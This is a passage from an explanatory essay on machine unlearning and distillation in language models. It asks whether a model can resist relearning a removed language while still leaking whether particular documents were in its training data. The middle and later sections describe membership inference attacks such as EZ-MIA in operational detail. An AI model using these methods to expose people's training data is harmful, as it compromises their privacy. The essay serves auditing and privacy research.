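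Translation leaves much less freedom than open-ended writing, which may explain part of the contrast with Borkar and colleagues' results. The choice of comparison also matters, because a student can memorise less than its teacher but more than a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

### Temperature has opposite effects

Many distillation methods divide the teacher's logits by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of 87, 12 and 2 percent at a temperature of 1, and 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature flattens the target probabilities and gives the less likely options more influence on the student.

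Borkar and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced verbatim memorisation, but Jagielski and colleagues found that they made membership inference somewhat easier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 cut the attack's true-positive rate on Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 students by a factor of about four.

Both results make sense if the two risks depend on different parts of the teacher's prediction. To recite a text, a student must rank the right token first at every step, and a flatter target trains it to be less confident in that token. Membership clues can also lie in the small probabilities, such as the slight chance of "bird" that the teacher assigned to the red images, and a higher temperature raises those probabilities. But the membership result comes from image classifiers and the memorisation result from language models, and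 neither study measured both risks in the same students at different temperatures. A developer therefore can't assume that changing the temperature always lowers one risk and raises the other.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we distinguish reciting a text from revealing that it was in the training data. In the earlier LiRA example, models had an average loss of 3.4 on a letter they had never trained on and 3.2 on one they had. Those losses correspond to probabilities of about 3.3 and 4 percent for each correct token. A model with such low probabilities would almost never reproduce 50 tokens in a row, so the letter would be safe by Borkar and colleagues' test. Yet an attacker with good shadow models would find the lower loss 7.4 times as likely if the letter had been in the training data as if it had not.

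The studies also summarise risk differently. A memorisation rate of 0.07 percent is an average over a million texts, and it still amounts to about 700 reproduced texts. Jagielski and colleagues looked at each example separately and found that distillation gave some almost no protection, even though it lowered the average risk.

The studies also differ in what data the student saw. Jagielski and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept the private records out of distillation, so any leak came through the teacher. Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same texts. It is therefore impressive that their student recited so few of them, but this doesn't show that membership is hidden. Distillation gives little protection to a student's own training texts. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker had no access to the real teacher and trained a substitute on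 similar data. The attack still identified up to 1 percent of the student's examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, ten times the rate expected from guessing.

A record given only to the teacher during distillation can still leak. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. The student received only a question, while the teacher also received a reference answer. A hospital might similarly give the teacher confidential notes and the student only the case description.

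Lu and colleagues' attack assumes that the attacker already has the question and the reference answer. The attacker has the student write eight new answers, then compares the student's probability for each token with the highest probability from eight reference models that never trained on the record. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the attack's average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best older attack on each student. For one mathematics student, the loss on the reference answer gave an AUC of only 0.516, so a simple audit would have found almost nothing. Training with differential privacy reduced the attack's performance to close to chance, but also removed most of the improvement from distillation.

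None of these studies applied unlearning to the teacher before distillation. Their results show what can pass from an ordinary teacher to a student, which may differ from what passes when the teacher's knowledge has been suppressed.

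## Can a model resist relearning and still leak membership?

Suppose the developer suppresses Korean in the reference model and distils the result into a fresh student, which then regains Korean no faster than the English-only model learns it. The removal of Korean has passed its test, but the letter writer may still have a problem. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A relearning test for a whole domain measures an average over many texts.
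2. Membership inference concerns single documents, and it can succeed on a few of them without noticeably changing that average.
3. Removing a capability doesn't require matching a model retrained without particular records.
4. The distillation texts may include the forget documents, so the student can learn about them directly and the teacher no longer limits what it can leak.

If these are true, a student model can relearn slowly and still reveal that her letters were in the training data. The argument doesn't show how often this happens.

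### One average and many documents

The first premise is true of Lee and colleagues' test, which tracked average loss on Korean text the models had never trained on. That text couldn't include the letters, so an unusually low loss on them wouldn't affect the average. The premise isn't true of every relearning test. An auditor could train the unlearned model on half of a letter and check whether the model recovers the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did with facts.

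Two quantities that Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues discuss help to explain why the average and the single document can come apart. The self-influence of a training example i is

Pr[a model trained with i predicts i correctly] − Pr[a model trained without i predicts i correctly]

and its cross-influence on another example j is

Pr[a model trained with i predicts j correctly] − Pr[a model trained without i predicts j correctly]

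For example, if 30 percent of models trained with a letter complete one of its lines correctly, and 5 percent of models trained without it do, the letter's self-influence on that line is 0.25. Its cross-influence on a Korean news article is probably close to zero. A membership attack on the letter depends on its self-influence, while relearning speed depends on something more like the combined cross-influence of all the Korean training text on Korean in general. A letter full of unusual names can easily have high self-influence and almost no cross-influence.

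### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor computes a membership score for 1,000 letters from the training data (members) and 1,000 similar letters that the model never saw (non-members). The scores of the non-members and 950 of the members follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1). The model retains a trace of the other 50 members, and their scores follow N(3,1).

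The AUC is barely above chance:

AUC = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.983 ≈ 0.52

Here 0.983 is the chance that one of the 50 exposed members scores higher than a random non-member. With 1,000 letters in each group, an AUC of 0.52 isn't statistically different from 0.5 at the usual 5 percent level, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would probably find no leak.

Suppose the auditor flags every letter with a score above 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent. This flags about 10 non-members, 9.5 ordinary members and 37.5 exposed members, so the attack identifies 4.7 percent of members. If members and non-members were equally likely beforehand, a flagged letter is a member with probability 47/57, or about 82 percent. With one member for every 100 non-members, the probability falls to about 4 percent.

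The relearning curve for Korean may not show any of this. Each step of Lee and colleagues' attack used up to 8 × 2,048 = 16,384 tokens. If each letter has 500 tokens, the 50 exposed letters contain 25,000 tokens, or about one and a half steps of training. Even if the student had kept everything it could learn about Korean from those letters, it would start only about that far ahead in a 500-step test that records the loss every five steps.

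This estimate assumes that few documents are exposed. If 5 percent of the Korean half of the data left traces, that would be 50 million tokens, about six times as many as the full relearning run uses. The curve might then move, unless the traces were details such as names and phone numbers, which don't help with other Korean text.

In a more extreme case, the English-only model would be trained on just 20 of the letters until it could recite them. Anyone could then tell that it had trained on those letters. But those 10,000 tokens, however often repeated, can't teach a model much Korean, so it should still learn the language almost as slowly as before. Nobody seems to have run this experiment.

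### What capability removal requires

Whether the third premise is true depends on the definition of capability removal. Lee and colleagues judge a model by its performance on what it should keep, and on the unwanted task after someone has tried to restore that ability. Neither measurement depends on what happened to a particular letter, so the premise holds under their definition.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which removal succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, in distribution, from one retrained without S_full, the complete set of training examples of the behaviour. A model that met this standard would have lost the letters along with Korean, so the premise would be false. But a relearning test can't establish that a model meets the standard, because the test measures only one property of the model.

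A model that met the standard would also relearn at the same speed as the English-only model, because relearning speed depends only on the weights and on how the attacker trains them.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, prove a related result about recovery. Suppose a developer has calculated, for one retrained model, a statistical limit on how much performance an attacker can restore by moving the weights up to a distance η. The same limit applies to an unlearned model with probability at least

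exp(−ε) × (p − δ)

where p is the probability that another retraining run would land within η of the first model. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and p = 0.9, this is about 81 percent. Large networks trained from different random seeds usually end up far apart, though, so p may be close to zero, and then the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Letters among the distillation texts

The premise about distillation texts describes Lee and colleagues' procedure accurately, since they distilled on the reference model's own training texts. If D stands for those texts, the limit set by the data processing inequality becomes

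I(M; S) ≤ I(M; T, D)

where M is whether the letters were in the training data, T is the teacher and S is the student. When D contains the letters, it answers the question completely, so the inequality no longer rules out any amount of leakage. That doesn't mean the student actually leaks.

It's not obvious how the student would leak membership, because a MaxEnt teacher gives nearly the same probabilities whatever the letter says. The student may match its teacher slightly better on texts it trained on than on new ones. Its predictions for the letters it trained on would then be slightly closer to uniform than its predictions for other Korean letters, and an attacker would look for unusually even probabilities instead of an unusually low loss. This is a guess, but Jagielski and colleagues did identify some of their students' own training examples. Their attacks were also strongest when the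 teacher and student trained on similar data, and in Unlearn-and-Distill the two use the same texts.

A developer can avoid this risk with little effort by leaving the letters out of the distillation data, which restores the limit set by the teacher. But this works only if the request arrives before distillation and the developer can find every copy. *Less is More* (2026) raises a related problem. Most unlearning methods need the forget examples as input, so the developer has to process sensitive data again to remove it.

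### Revealing a topic or a document

Some leaks show that a developer removed a subject, while others show which texts the developer used. MaxEnt left the reference model with a Korean loss of 12.38, close to the 12.45 that comes from guessing evenly among all tokens. A model that had never learned Korean would probably still favour punctuation, numerals, common English words and anything that had appeared earlier in the passage. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities could suspect, from a single Korean paragraph, that the developer had deliberately removed the language. The same is true of the student, because it copies those probabilities.

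An observer can learn the topic from this, but nothing about the letters. If the predictions were exactly uniform, every Korean text would have a loss of 12.45 per token, whether or not it was in the training data, so an attack based on loss would have an AUC of exactly 0.5.

The reverse is also possible. A student could handle Korean just as the English-only model does, apart from a slightly lower loss on a few letters. It would show no sign that the developer had removed a language, but anyone with copies of those letters could use the lower loss to infer that they were in the training data.

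The comparison texts determine which kind of leak an audit detects. Comparing Korean members with English non-members would detect the missing language, which an auditor could easily mistake for membership leakage. To test whether the model leaks the letters' membership, the auditor needs similar Korean letters that the model never saw.

How much each leak matters depends on the removal request. A company that removes knowledge of dangerous biology may be happy to announce it. When the request concerns one person, the two kinds of disclosure can merge. If a model performs strangely on everything about a particular patient, an observer can infer that someone asked to have that patient's records removed, even without identifying any of them.

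### Passing a membership test and relearning quickly

A model could also relearn quickly without leaking membership. In the oracle-matching experiment, the student that started as the reference model learned to copy the English-only model's outputs, yet regained Korean quickly. If its outputs had matched exactly, no attack based on outputs could have distinguished the two models, and the letters would have been as safe from such an attack as if the student had never trained on them. The actual match was close but imperfect, and Lee and colleagues' published results don't appear to include a membership test, so the student's resistance to these attacks is an inference.

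Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues observe that removing the influence of a single record from a model trained with differential privacy requires almost no change. The model could still be fluent in Korean, and if a developer then suppressed Korean with light fine-tuning, the language would probably return as fast as in other suppressed models. The privacy protection weakens as the number of records to be removed grows. In the simplest form of differential privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records, so ε = 0.1 for one record becomes a weak ε = 3 for 30.

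Exact deletion also leaves whatever the model learned from other records, such as newspaper reports of the events in the letters. That is a failure for a developer who wants to remove a subject. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues advise against using membership inference to judge capability removal, because the attack might fail on every text in the forget set while the model still has knowledge of the subject from other texts.

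They cite experiments on corrupted training data to show that a method for one aim can fail badly at the other. When researchers knew only some of the corrupted examples, methods designed to remove specific records failed catastrophically at removing the corruption as a whole. In other work they describe, models trained with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the exact answers they were meant to forget, but produced paraphrases of them.

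Yoon, Jun and No add that training on a set of documents can leave a model with general habits, such as a writing style or a way of using tools, that extend well beyond those documents. A test that checks only whether the model still answers questions about the documents would miss these habits.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that a failed membership attack doesn't show forgetting. They prove that a model's hidden features represent unlearned examples differently from examples it never saw, so attacks that treat the two as equivalent overstate how well unlearning worked. They call this bias unavoidable, but that can't be true of exact retraining, because a retrained model has never seen the removed examples.

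There is also some measured evidence from language models. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, studied roughly 400 unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, using TOFU's fictional authors. For each test of forgetting, they kept only the usable models that had passed it. They then trained these models on the forget set and calculated

robustness = change in the retrained model's score / change in the unlearned model's score

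with a maximum of 1. A membership test based on loss scored 0.57. For a single model, that would mean its membership score had moved about 1.75 times as far as the retrained model's after the same training. Models that had passed the membership test therefore tended to regain the signal faster than a model that had never had it. Some of them may have gone too far in the other direction during unlearning, which would have given their scores further to climb.

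### The four combinations

The table gives one case for each combination, assuming the attacker has only the final model's outputs. "Slow" means about as slow as the English-only model.

| | Membership hidden | Membership leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow relearning** | The English-only model. It never trained on Korean, so it holds nothing about the Korean letters. | A fresh student whose distillation texts included the letters. Experiments have shown the slow relearning, but the leakage is inferred. |
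| **Fast relearning** | The reference model after learning to copy the English-only model's outputs. Experiments have shown the fast relearning, but the hidden membership is inferred. | A model suppressed with GradDiff. Experiments have shown both properties, but on different models. |

An attacker who also had the reference model could compare it with the final model, which might move a case from the left column to the right.

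### Would a suppressed teacher have anything to leak?

One objection is that suppression destroys the clues to membership before distillation begins. This objection is largely convincing for the MaxEnt teacher. The reference model's loss on Korean was 8.98 below that of uniform guessing, but after suppression the difference was only 0.07, less than 1 percent as large. In the earlier LiRA example, training on a letter lowered the model's loss on it by 0.2. If suppression shrank that effect in the same proportion, about 0.0016 would remain, which would be very hard to detect against the random variation between models.

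RMU raised the Korean loss much less, so the RMU teacher's predictions still contained a good deal of information about Korean text, possibly including traces of particular letters.

Suppression also deliberately leaves the retained domain alone. If the letter writer had also posted a letter in English, or quoted a page of English in a Korean one, the teacher would probably still retain any trace of that text, and distillation could pass some of it on to the student. This may be the most likely way for a student to resist relearning Korean and still leak membership, and it could happen even if the removal of Korean were flawless. It's less surprising, though, because nobody tried to remove the English text.

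### Does less memorisation mean less leakage?

Borkar and colleagues found that distillation greatly reduces verbatim memorisation, but this doesn't rule out membership leakage, because an attacker can sometimes tell that a model was trained on a text even if the model can't reproduce it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents an attack that detects training texts without needing the model to reproduce them.

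Their attack, EZ-MIA, finds the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong and compares the correct token's probability in that model with its probability in the original pretrained model. Suppose the next word in a letter is "Busan" and both models predict "Seoul", but fine-tuning has raised the probability of "Busan" from 2 to 5 percent. A recitation test would find nothing, because the fine-tuned model would still get the word wrong. If such probabilities rise much more than they fall across the whole text, the model was probably trained on it.

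At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, EZ-MIA detected 14.0 percent of fine-tuned models' training texts, compared with 1.8 percent for earlier work. It needs one pass through the fine-tuned model and one through its pretrained version, with no extra training. A fresh student has no pretrained version, so an attacker would have to substitute another model, such as one trained on similar data, and the attack might then work less well.

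### Is one pass through the data enough to leave a trace?

The most serious objection is that models trained on each text only once may leak very little. Lee and colleagues trained their reference language model on its data once, and did the same with the students in the oracle-matching experiment. A letter that appeared once in the data would therefore affect the teacher once and the student once. For most letters, the effect may be undetectable.

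The objection is weaker for letters that are unusual or widely copied online. It also relies on attacks that may be too weak or on texts that are too ordinary. EZ-MIA improved greatly on earlier attacks by reading the same kind of model in a better way, which suggests that the earlier low scores were partly due to weak attacks. Lu and colleagues similarly found strong leakage in a student model whose ordinary loss had shown almost none. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), which introduced the RULI attack, argues that testing randomly chosen records understates leakage.

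None of these results comes from a language model pretrained in a single pass, so they don't show that such a model would leak. They are still a reason to look for a few exposed documents before concluding that there are none.

### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have tested both relearning and membership leakage on the same distilled language model. The claim that such a model can resist relearning and still leak membership is therefore inferred from separate experiments.

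Some studies come close to answering this question. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of attack in one benchmark, but runs them on different models. It tests membership on an image classifier and GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, and recovery through fine-tuning on Zephyr, which has 7 billion. *UNO* (2025) reports both attacks on the same unlearned image generators. However, its membership attack had an AUC close to 0.5 on both the original and unlearned models, so it found no leak in the original models that unlearning could remove or leave behind.

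Reisizadeh and colleagues ran both relearning and membership tests on the same language models, including those treated with PARS, but none of these models were distilled. UNDIAL uses distillation and had a high erasure score and a very low membership score, but the erasure score doesn't measure resistance to relearning.

Dorna and colleagues also compared how well eight methods forget with how well they protect privacy. Their forgetting score combines four measures of the model's remaining knowledge and is higher when less remains. Their privacy score combines four membership attacks and equals 1 when the results match the retrained model's. The table shows six of the methods.

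| Model | Forgetting | Difference from retrained model | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 0 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| IdkNLL (trained to answer "I don't know") | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.003 |

GradDiff forgot the most and had by far the worst privacy score. Privacy scores seem to depend on how close a method came to the retrained model's level of forgetting. SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, came closest and had the best score. The way the researchers chose settings may have exaggerated the problem. They tried 27 combinations for each method and selected the best by forgetting and general usefulness alone, because a developer normally has no retrained model to measure privacy against. That could favour settings that forget too much.

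The closest measured match to the argument comes from image classifiers. Some people protect images they publish by adding faint noise that makes them hard for a model to learn from. Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 that included such images, made the classifiers unlearn whole classes, and then tried to restore the lost accuracy by moving the weights a limited distance. After unlearning by gradient ascent or by influence functions, which estimate each example's effect on the weights, accuracy on the protected classes returned almost to its original level. After unlearning by fine-tuning on the retain set, the classifiers resisted recovery about as well as a retrained model, and sometimes better.

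Yet a membership attack using the clean originals of the protected pictures could also be more successful after fine-tuning than on the retrained model. After unlearning by influence functions, a classifier's accuracy suggested that it had forgotten the clean pictures, but membership leakage stayed the same or grew.

The fine-tuned classifiers resisted one kind of recovery and still leaked membership, as expected from the argument. But they had trained on the noisy versions of the pictures, while the attack used the clean ones, and moving weights a limited distance is a weaker test than 500 steps of relearning. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also tested a language model with 7 billion weights, but reported only its accuracy and how easily the removed tasks came back.
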